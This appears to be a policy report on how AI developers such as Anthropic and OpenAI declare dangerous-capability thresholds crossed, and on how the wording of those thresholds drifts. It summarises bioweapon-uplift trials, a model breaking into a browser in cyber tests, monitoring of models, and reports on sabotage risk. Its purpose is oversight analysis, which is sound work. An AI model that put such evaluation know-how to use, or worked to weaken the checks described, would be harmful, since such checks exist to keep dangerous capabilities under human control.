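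Asking the developer what result would lead it to declare the threshold crossed can help show whether it is unsure about the model or about the threshold. If its assessors agree on an answer, they are mainly unsure about the model, but if they can't agree, they are at least partly unsure about what the threshold means.

### Claude Opus 4 and a result too close to call

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards against the model being stolen or misused for weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them but "could not rule out the need", and applied them "as a precautionary measure".

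Much of this doubt was about the model. In one trial, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below both figures, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

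That seems reasonable. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. A written plan is also weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory. Larger groups and more realistic tests would have reduced these doubts.

Anthropic's wording leaves the meaning of the threshold unsettled. A footnote describes it as helping people with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, but the main text of the same document refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" them. Experts who questioned Opus 4 found substantially more risk at some stages, along with critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These findings suggest that Opus 4 was near or past the threshold if help with one stage is enough, but further from it if people need help with the whole sequence.

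Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, quote Anthropic as saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". This could mean that Anthropic needed more time or that no available test would have been good enough. Elsewhere, Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as it approaches a threshold, which suggests it hoped to find out eventually.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic said its policy required the higher protections for any model that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so uncertainty alone would make them compulsory. But it also wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests they were optional. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model in this way, partly to get practice. The decision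 therefore reflected a forecast as well as the tests of Opus 4.

If a developer promises to do something once a model crosses a threshold, a precautionary verdict leaves it unclear whether the developer must now do it. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The commenter wondered whether this difference meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

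### ChatGPT agent and many small steps

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles the puzzle of the hundred checkpoints. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement might look minor, but OpenAI believed that together they could take a model across the threshold. It only had to apply the safeguards somewhere near the threshold, without working out which improvement crossed it.

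The evidence about ChatGPT agent was mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The clearest benefit was therefore for people who may not count as novices. More time with the model could show how much it helps each group, but it wouldn't settle which groups count as novices.

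Some of this was lost in the reporting. Fortune (2025) wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". High does mean that in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI had not established that this model could provide such assistance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* kept the caveat, praising OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but still described OpenAI as "classifying" the system as High.

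### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that can't confirm a crossing

OpenAI said that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High in cybersecurity, and predicted that models would soon cross the threshold. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company could not be certain that the model had the relevant capabilities.

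OpenAI used three kinds of test: hacking-competition problems, attacks on known types of web application, and multi-step operations on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required level on all three. OpenAI regards this as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because none of the tests involves a realistic, well-defended target. On this view, a model that fails any of the tests has not crossed the threshold, but passing all three shows only that OpenAI cannot rule out that it has.

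Passing is still some evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a reader initially gives a model a 20% chance of being High, and that every High model would pass the three tests, as would 40% of the others. When the model passes, the reader should raise her estimate to about 38%, since 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.38. She should still think the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, even though OpenAI can't rule it out.

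A small improvement may be enough to change the statement. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking-competition problems, and scored 90% against 87% on the web applications, a difference of about three attempts in 102. OpenAI had held GPT-5.2-Codex back for insufficient consistency, which the web test is meant to measure, so those few attempts may have mattered. The new model may also have improved more on the simulated network.

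Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described previous models as having been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". OpenAI may have had better evidence about the more recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but for GPT-5.3-Codex it had said only that it couldn't rule out High.

### What changed for Astra in 25 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. By 1 September, it was ready to say that Astra met the threshold.

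OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how further tests can remove doubt about a model. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They couldn't be sure that Astra could also break into the official release, so they asked it to adapt the attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

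OpenAI doesn't give a date for this test, and it had already mentioned expert assessments on 7 August, so readers can't tell whether the browser result was one of the reasons it changed its mind.

OpenAI also had to decide what counts as "hardened", and outside testing shows why that decision matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in several widely used systems. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

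Irregular and OpenAI could both be right, because Irregular may have chosen tougher targets or may require more protection before it calls a target "fully hardened". To agree with OpenAI, a reader who thinks Critical requires success against targets as tough as Irregular's has to rely on OpenAI's browser and operating system being that tough. Agreeing is much easier with a looser definition of "hardened", because some of Irregular's results then count too.

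Most likely, OpenAI both learned more about Astra and settled, perhaps without much discussion, on a reading of the threshold that Astra satisfied. If it was already using that reading on 7 August, only the evidence changed. Knowing what result OpenAI was waiting for in August would help, but OpenAI didn't mention one in either announcement.

In the card for Astra, OpenAI also judged that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement. For biology and chemistry, it first wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches High. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the evidence meant Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. A reader who stopped at "determined" would think OpenAI had established that Astra crossed the threshold.

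### The case for acting before the answer is known

Developers can defend all these precautions by comparing expected costs. In this invented example, safeguards cost $10 million. If the model has crossed the threshold, releasing it without safeguards leads to an expected $500 million of harm, and safeguards would prevent 80% of that. If it hasn't crossed, there is no harm to prevent. The table shows the total expected cost, in millions of dollars, for different chances that the model has crossed.

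| Chance that the model has crossed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 50% | 250 | 60 |

If safeguards cost $10 million and would save $400 million if the model has crossed the threshold, they are worth their cost when the chance of a crossing is above 2.5%. A developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would wait far too long, possibly for years in biology, where it is especially hard to prove that a model helps with every stage of an attack.

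The argument doesn't justify every precaution. If halting development would cost $100 million and prevent the same share of the harm, it would be worthwhile only above a 25% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. At 10%, the developer should apply the safeguards and continue development.

Real safeguards also burden developers and users. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development to tighten its controls. It also warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

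The table simplifies by assuming that harm begins at the threshold, when a model just below a threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it. This gradual increase in danger helps the case for precaution when the doubt is about the standard. If a developer knows that its model raises a novice's chance of success by 7 points, it can estimate the resulting harm and compare that with the cost of safeguards without first deciding whether 7 points is "significant".

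### Does habitual precaution make verdicts empty?

The more readily a developer takes precautions, the less readers can learn from them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. One developer applies safeguards to 95% of the models that have crossed and 20% of those that haven't. If it applies them to the new model, the reader should raise her estimate to 67%. A more cautious developer applies safeguards to every model that has crossed and 90% of those that haven't. If this developer applies them to the new model, she should raise her estimate only to 32%.

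OpenAI's statements about biology have started to look like those of the more cautious developer. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI repeated its sentence about lacking "definitive evidence" almost word for word. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models", and it took the same precaution with Astra, 14 months after ChatGPT agent. Astra is far more capable in general than ChatGPT agent, but readers can't tell from the label whether it is more dangerous in biology. Anthropic has a similar habit, and wrote in July 2026 that it treats Claude Opus 5 "as having CB-1 capabilities", its term for the ability to help with known weapons.

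A developer could reply that safeguards are there to protect people, not to inform readers. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but readers still learn little from the label. A better reply is that decisions not to apply safeguards become more informative. If the very cautious developer declined to apply them to a model, readers could conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, since that developer applies them to every model that has. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was informative for a related reason. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested at the same time, did not need ASL-3 protections, so readers could learn that it was more concerned about Opus 4.

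Developers can also publish the evidence behind the label. OpenAI's card reports that Astra exceeded the warning levels on three of four biology tests for High, and that two of those three tests may be saturated, so readers can judge for themselves how much the results show. The objection is therefore serious mainly for people who see only the word "High".

### Can precaution postpone the answer forever?

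Once safeguards are in place, a developer may have little reason to find out whether the model needs them. For the model with a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, the expected cost with safeguards is $20 million. A free, perfect test would let the developer apply safeguards only if the model had crossed, reducing the expected cost to $11 million. The test is therefore worth at most $9 million to the developer. If it costs more than that, the developer will save money by never running it.

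Other people may still need to know whether the model has really crossed the threshold. If a developer relies on safeguards to make a release acceptable and those safeguards fail, the resulting harm depends on whether the model has crossed it. Governments and rival developers could also use the result, but the developer has no reason to count their benefits when deciding whether to find out.

Some steps towards an answer would be fairly easy. On one of its biology tests, OpenAI set the warning level at 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but refused many others, and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Counting refusals as correct is prudent, but it leaves a wide range of possible scores. OpenAI could narrow that range by giving the same questions to a version of Astra that rarely refuses, as it did in its tests for Critical. The result might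 not settle much if the test is saturated, but it would show whether Astra had exceeded the warning level.

Astra's cyber verdict shows that a precaution can quickly lead to a definite answer. One reason may be that safeguards for a Critical model are very expensive, so OpenAI stood to save a lot if it could show that Astra hadn't crossed the threshold. Cyberattacks are also much easier to test than biological ones.

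The difficulty of testing in biology can excuse a delay only when the doubt is about the model. Anthropic might have needed months of laboratory work to find out how much Opus 4 helped at each stage of making a weapon, but it could have decided in an afternoon whether the threshold meant helping with one stage or with all of them.

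## When the standard moves between verdicts

A developer can settle a question like that by rewriting the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It can also leave the wording alone and keep giving verdicts, each of which may narrow down where the threshold lies. Either way, "not crossed" may mean something different in the next verdict.

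### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a predecessor of this threshold for models that could substantially improve how moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic applied the threshold to models that could "significantly help threat actors" obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

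That wording lasted three months, until version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use such a model for every step from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Version 3.4, in force since July, keeps this wording.

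The table compares the two versions.

| | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of help** | Significantly help | Substitute for scarce expertise | Excludes models that only speed a team up or improve its chances |
| **Task** | Create or obtain, and deploy | Everything from design to spread | Excludes help with obtaining an existing weapon, and probably help with a single stage |
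| **Actor** | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | May admit models that only well-funded teams can use |
| **Harm** | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Admits models that help with weapons on the scale of COVID-19 |
| **Baseline** | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | May admit models that add little to today's AI but a lot to that of 2023 |

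A model can cross either threshold without crossing the other, so neither is simply stricter. Suppose a model raises an expert team's chance of making a weapon far worse than COVID-19 from 10% to 30%, mostly by saving months of planning, but the team still needs its specialist. On most readings the model significantly helps, so it crosses the old threshold but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, crosses the new threshold but not the old one.

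Critics focused on models of the first kind. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" and says the change weakens the policy. He argues that the lack of a world-class virologist is only one of many barriers, and that a well-funded state might manage with a group of second-tier ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes the change as raising the bar. Neither piece mentions that the change also lowered the required level of harm.

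"Strictly" is therefore too strong, but the critics are probably right about today's models. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic kept the same response for models that cross the threshold. It would extend its protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. These measures do not apply to any model that the new wording excludes.

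In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the first to use the new wording, Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It also believes its past arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would still work under the new wording.

That may well be true. If replacing a specialist is harder than significantly helping, a model that doesn't help significantly won't replace one either. But it is more important for readers to know whether a model that falls short of the new threshold would also have fallen short of the old one.

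### Judging one model under both wordings

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, by which it meant that the model could not significantly help people make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. It gave Mythos 5 the same verdict in June, but this time it meant that the model could not replace a scarce specialist. A reader comparing the two verdicts may assume that Anthropic ruled out the same thing both times.

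A developer that rewords a threshold can make the old and new verdicts comparable by judging one model under both wordings. If the verdicts agree, the revision did not change that model's result. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers can see that the revision changed the result and debate whether it was justified.

Anthropic came close to doing this for Opus 4.8. It argued that the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the threshold under the old wording. If Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos Preview at anything relevant, it wouldn't have crossed either. Anthropic relied on this argument to skip expert testing and trials with human participants.

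*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests. One measures whether a model can design DNA that evades the screening used by synthesis companies, which Anthropic treats as relevant to known weapons rather than novel ones. The other measures how well a model predicts the function of RNA sequences, and Opus 4.8 led by only 0.786 to 0.768. It did much worse than Mythos Preview at ranking the most promising sequences, which Anthropic says is a better measure for telling recent models apart. Opus 4.8 therefore probably falls short of both the old threshold and the new one. Mowshowitz also understood that it hadn't crossed the old threshold, and wanted Anthropic to say so explicitly if it had crossed only that one.

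Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is very close to the old threshold's wording. But the old threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19, so that assessment doesn't prove Mythos 5 would have crossed it. Anthropic could resolve this by saying whether the help extends to weapons that harmful.

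### What a series of verdicts adds up to

A standard can also become clearer while its wording stays the same. Suppose a specialist's work consists of ten tasks, and a model's degree is the number of them it can do as well as the specialist. The standard is the lowest degree at which the developer counts a model as a substitute. Readers initially think every number from 1 to 10 is equally likely to be the standard.

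If the developer says "not crossed" about a model that can do 2 tasks, the standard must be at least 3. If it says "crossed" about a model that can do 9, the standard can't be higher than 9. As long as the developer keeps to one standard and applies it correctly, its verdicts add up to two limits:

highest degree judged "not crossed" < standard ≤ lowest degree judged "crossed"

The table shows what happens when the developer judges four increasingly capable models and none of them crosses the threshold. The last column takes the position of someone who knows how the earlier models did but knows only the verdict on the new one. Before each verdict, she considers every degree from 1 to 10 equally likely, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can do at least six tasks.

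| Model | Tasks it can do | Possible standards after "not crossed" | Bits about the standard, if the result is known | Chance of six or more tasks, if only the verdict is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 to 10 | 0.32 | 22% |
| B | 4 | 5 to 10 | 0.42 | 23% |
| C | 6 | 7 to 10 | 0.58 | 26% |
| D | 8 | 9 or 10 | 1.00 | 33% |

Someone who has seen the results learns three times as much about the standard from Model D's verdict as from Model A's. By then, the standard must be 9 or 10.

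The reader who knows only the verdict finds each successive "not crossed" less reassuring. The verdict on Model A lowers her estimate from 50% to 22%. The verdict on Model D lowers it only to 33%, because she has learned that the developer says "not crossed" even about a model that can do six tasks. If the developer said the same about a fifth model, her estimate would fall only to 41%.

A verdict of "not crossed" raises the lower limit on the threshold only if the model is more capable than every model that has already received that verdict. Readers therefore learned almost nothing new about Anthropic's standard for novel weapons from the verdict on Opus 4.8. The same is true of Claude Opus 5, whose chemical and biological risk Anthropic judged to be no greater than that of Mythos 5. The most informative of the four verdicts are those on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but they concern different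 wordings of the threshold, so Anthropic has to some extent started the series again.

The developer in the example may not have had a fixed standard. It could have required 3 tasks when it judged Model A, 5 for Model B, 7 for Model C and 9 for Model D, and readers would have seen the same verdicts.

They should still become somewhat suspicious. If the standard never moved, there was only a 20% chance at the start that all four models would fall short of it. A developer that always puts the standard just above its latest model would produce this series every time. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the developer does this should raise her estimate to 36%. A single "crossed" verdict would show that it doesn't.

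If a developer says that one model crossed a threshold and later says that another model, at least as capable in every relevant way, did not, the standard must have moved. Changes in the standard can't be detected this way if the developer has never announced a crossing.

### Telling clarification from drift

Changing a threshold is sometimes right. In April 2026, Anthropic specified what has to double in its AI research threshold. This was a clarification, because Anthropic chose between readings that the existing wording already allowed.

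A developer may also decide that a threshold was in the wrong place. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In October 2024 it decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for them, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further testing. This loosened the policy, but Anthropic admitted that and gave a reason critics could dispute.

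Drift is different because the standard changes in response to the models' results. A developer tests a model, finds that it does more than the threshold seemed to allow, and decides that the threshold must have meant something more demanding. The developer may be sincere, since people who have just seen a capable model do nothing terrible have some reason to think that danger begins at a higher level of capability.

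Drift undermines promises made in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, which bind the company to very little if it can change the "if" after testing the model.

In his review of the August risk report (thezvi), Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically hasn't crossed. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending, and should sometimes keep following a rule that has come to look silly.

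Calling the novel-weapons revision a "clarification" misdescribes the text, because the new wording goes beyond the admissible readings of the old one in two directions. It excludes some models that "significantly help" in any ordinary sense of the phrase, and it includes weapons comparable to COVID-19, which "far beyond" ruled out.

It may still accurately describe what Anthropic had intended. In April, Anthropic judged the threshold "not crossed" because Mythos Preview was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Those are good reasons to think that a model can't replace a leading scientist, but weaker reasons to think that it can't significantly help one. Anthropic's assessors may therefore have been using something like the new standard before anyone wrote it down. If so, the standard they used hardly changed in May, but readers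 who had taken "significantly help" literally had misunderstood it.

The lower harm requirement also counts against drift, because a company that only wanted to keep its next model below the threshold would have had no reason to lower that requirement. The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic changed the wording a month before it published its verdict on Mythos 5, a model it found much harder to judge than earlier ones. The dates alone don't show whether early results from Mythos 5 prompted the change. On balance, Anthropic was probably trying to write down what its assessors already had in mind, but the new wording also excludes a kind of help that its models were starting to provide.

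Developers can achieve much the same thing by changing the required safeguards instead of the threshold. In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model past its safeguards than by stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but anyone looking for drift should check for changes to the safeguards a crossing requires as well as to the threshold itself.

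A developer can also respond to a difficult case without changing the threshold or the verdict. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and thought its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic maintained that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote the report anyway.

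### Vehicles in the park

Judges also have to apply vague wording. H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart holds that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule and has to decide what the rule ought to cover.

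On Hart's account, a judge may interpret a ban on vehicles in a park as not covering roller skates, but only a legislature can exempt cars. A model that triples an expert team's chance of success seems to fall within the core meaning of "significantly help". Anthropic could exclude such a model only by amending the threshold, so "revision" is the better name for what the company did.

Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that the core isn't so secure. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it is hard to believe the rule is meant to keep it out. Fuller concludes that judges need to consider a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear.

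Anthropic could defend its revision in the same way. A model that saves experts time does help them significantly, but perhaps the threshold was only ever meant for models that let new groups make weapons they couldn't otherwise make. People also disagree about the threshold's purpose, though. If Mowshowitz is right that many obstacles together prevent an attack, a threshold based on only one of them serves its purpose badly.

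### When vague wording is worth the trouble

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) asks when lawmakers should be precise. Lawyers call a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed a standard. (Elsewhere in this report, "standard" means the degree at which a capability threshold lies.) Kaplow sees the difference as mainly one of timing, because lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard much of its content afterwards.

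A precise law takes more work to write but less to apply, so precision saves work overall when officials will apply the law often. The same reasoning applies to capability thresholds. Suppose a developer would need 40 weeks of staff time to write a precise threshold and 2 weeks to apply it to each model, while a vague threshold would take 5 weeks to write and 7 to apply. The precise version would take less total time only after seven models. If the developer expects to learn so much about the threat by its third or fourth model that it will have to rewrite the threshold, it should choose the vague version.

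This is a fair defence of thresholds such as "significantly help", which Anthropic replaced after three months. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations will become more specific as it learns more. But Kaplow also counts the burden on people who must predict how officials will apply a law. A vague threshold mainly burdens outsiders, since the developer's own assessors can ask one another what it means.

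Vague laws can become more precise without new legislation. Once a court has decided that the park rule allows roller skates, skaters no longer have to guess whether it does. Kaplow points out that such a precedent can turn a standard into a rule for later cases.

How much a precedent settles depends on what binds later courts. Larry Alexander's *Constrained by Precedent* (1989) compares several answers. Under what he calls the result model, a court must follow an earlier decision only when the new case is at least as strong a case for the same result. If a court has allowed motor scooters under the park rule, later courts must also allow bicycles, which are quieter and slower, but they could still forbid motorcycles. The verdicts in the ten-task example work the same way. If a model that can do 8 tasks hasn't crossed the threshold, neither has one that can do 7.

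Under the rule model, which Alexander prefers, later courts must also follow the rule the earlier court laid down. If that court allowed scooters because they weigh under 100 kilograms, later courts would have to allow a motorcycle under that weight too.

Verdicts that come with reasons can likewise settle more about a capability threshold. Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's scientific limitations when it judged the model to be below the threshold, though it didn't say they were the only reason. If a later model overcomes them, Anthropic will need a new argument for "not crossed", and readers will know to look for it.

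### When the judge is also the defendant

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its verdicts and also propose changes to its policy, including the thresholds they apply. They can't rewrite a threshold alone, because the board has to approve changes to the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Having the same people write and apply a standard isn't necessarily a problem. English judges made most of the law of contract and negligence while applying it, one case at a time. Combining the jobs can even be useful, because a judge who wrote a rule doesn't have to guess what its author meant. Similarly, Anthropic is in a better position than anyone else to know whether it has clarified its own intent.

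The comparison with judges fails because a developer has a stake in the verdict, while a common-law judge deciding what counts as negligent driving usually has none. The developer built the model, wants to release it, and will be worse off if the verdict is "crossed". Nobody has the job of arguing for the other verdict, as an opposing lawyer would.

A developer also has less reason than a court to follow its own precedents. A court that dislikes an earlier decision has to distinguish the new case from it or openly overrule it, and a higher court can intervene. Nothing in the governance section of Anthropic's policy requires the officer to follow earlier interpretations of a threshold, or to explain a departure from them. Readers can use the two limits on the standard to work out what past verdicts imply, but they can't be confident that the next verdict will be consistent with those limits.

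In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart points out that an official scorer's decision in an ordinary game is final, but the scorer can still apply the scoring rule wrongly. He contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. An ordinary game can tolerate some bad decisions, Hart says, but if they become frequent enough, people are no longer playing the same game.

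A capability threshold with a clear core works as an ordinary standard. If a model plainly replaced leading weapons scientists and Anthropic announced that the threshold had not been crossed, outsiders could say the verdict was wrong. In the penumbra, where the wording doesn't settle the case, they can only say they would have decided differently. The larger the penumbra, and the more easily the developer can redraw the core, the closer its framework comes to scorer's discretion.

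Outside review could help, but Anthropic's policy requires it only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. A disputed verdict on novel weapons doesn't trigger it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, but The Next Web reports that it had not done so for the August report. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures. The reviewers could confirm that the board approved the new wording for novel weapons, but their task doesn't include judging whether the change was good.

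## When two assessors disagree

Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to review its August 2026 verdict that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but called it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold.

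Two assessors can disagree because they believe different things about the model, because they understand the threshold's words differently, or because they want the words to mean different things. More testing would help only if they disagree about the model.

### What would end the argument?

Suppose Ana and Ben are judging whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" a company's research. Both take this to mean that research goes at least twice as fast. Ana thinks it goes 2.2 times as fast and Ben thinks 1.6. They disagree about the model, and measurements they both accept would end the dispute.

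Now suppose they agree on every measurement. Each researcher gets twice as much done as before, but the company's models improve only 1.4 times as fast. Ana says "crossed" because she thinks the threshold is about researchers' productivity, and Ben says "not crossed" because he thinks it is about the models' rate of improvement. They disagree about what the developer meant, so the developer can end the dispute by publishing a definition, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it chose the rate of improvement.

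Finally, suppose the definition requires AI to be "substantially" responsible for the acceleration, and Ana and Ben agree that AI accounts for 40% of it. The developer never had a percentage in mind. Ana calls 40% substantial because she wants the threshold to give an early warning. Ben disagrees because he doesn't want the company to start expensive security work until it clearly has to. They are arguing about what percentage should count as substantial, and they are unlikely to settle that until they agree on what the threshold is for.

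The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call an argument of this last kind a "metalinguistic negotiation". In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), they borrow an example from Peter Ludlow, who heard people on sports radio arguing about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone could agree about how fast the horse had run, but they disagreed about whether a horse should count as an athlete. Barker's party host was telling a visitor how people already used "tall", while the sports fans were each using "athlete" in the way they thought everyone should.

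Plunkett and Sundell argue that adopting two words, one that covers horses and one that doesn't, wouldn't settle the dispute, because people care about a word for what depends on it. Calling someone an athlete honours them. People who argue about whether waterboarding is torture wouldn't be satisfied with two definitions either, because we treat a practice very differently once we call it torture. "Crossed" matters in the same way, because a developer's safeguards depend on it.

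A definition would also make Ana and Ben give the same verdict on the 40% case, so it can be hard to tell whether people are arguing about what a developer meant or what it should have meant. One test is whether they would accept any definition the developer gave. If Ana would object that a minimum of 50% defeats the purpose of the threshold, she wasn't just asking what it meant. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Without the words "dramatically accelerated", Ana and Ben have nothing to argue about in the productivity case, but in the 40% case they would still disagree about whether the company should start its security work.

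### Don't assessors think they are arguing about facts?

One objection is that people who disagree about a threshold don't think they are negotiating over a word. METR's reviewers wrote about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, not about how anyone should use "crossed", and the sports fans would probably also have said that they were talking about a horse.

Plunkett and Sundell respond to this in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021). They accept that on their view speakers are sometimes wrong about what they are doing, but they don't find this very surprising, because people can speak a language well without a correct theory of how their conversations work. What people do in an argument is often better evidence of what they are arguing about than how they describe it. For example, if two fans agree about every race Secretariat ran and keep arguing, they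 aren't looking for more facts about the horse.

I think this reply works for the horse, but the objection is stronger for capability thresholds. Unlike the word "athlete", a threshold has an author and an official text, so there is often a fact about what it means. The facts about a model are usually uncertain too, so a dispute isn't a negotiation just because it has lasted a long time. Assessors should first check whether agreed measurements would end it, and then whether a definition would.

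### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had a threshold for automated research since October 2024. It originally covered models that could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the effective scale of AI training. Anthropic explained dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, at the average 2018–2024 rate. It put that rate at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be roughly 1,000-fold. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two options into separate thresholds.

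Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept the comparison with 2018–2024 but left open what had to double, and version 3.1 settled that in April. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research itself. It will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

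1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has dramatically accelerated, for reasons that "likely relate" to the automation of AI research.

The second situation has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be "plausible" that automation, rather than, say, more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible for the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

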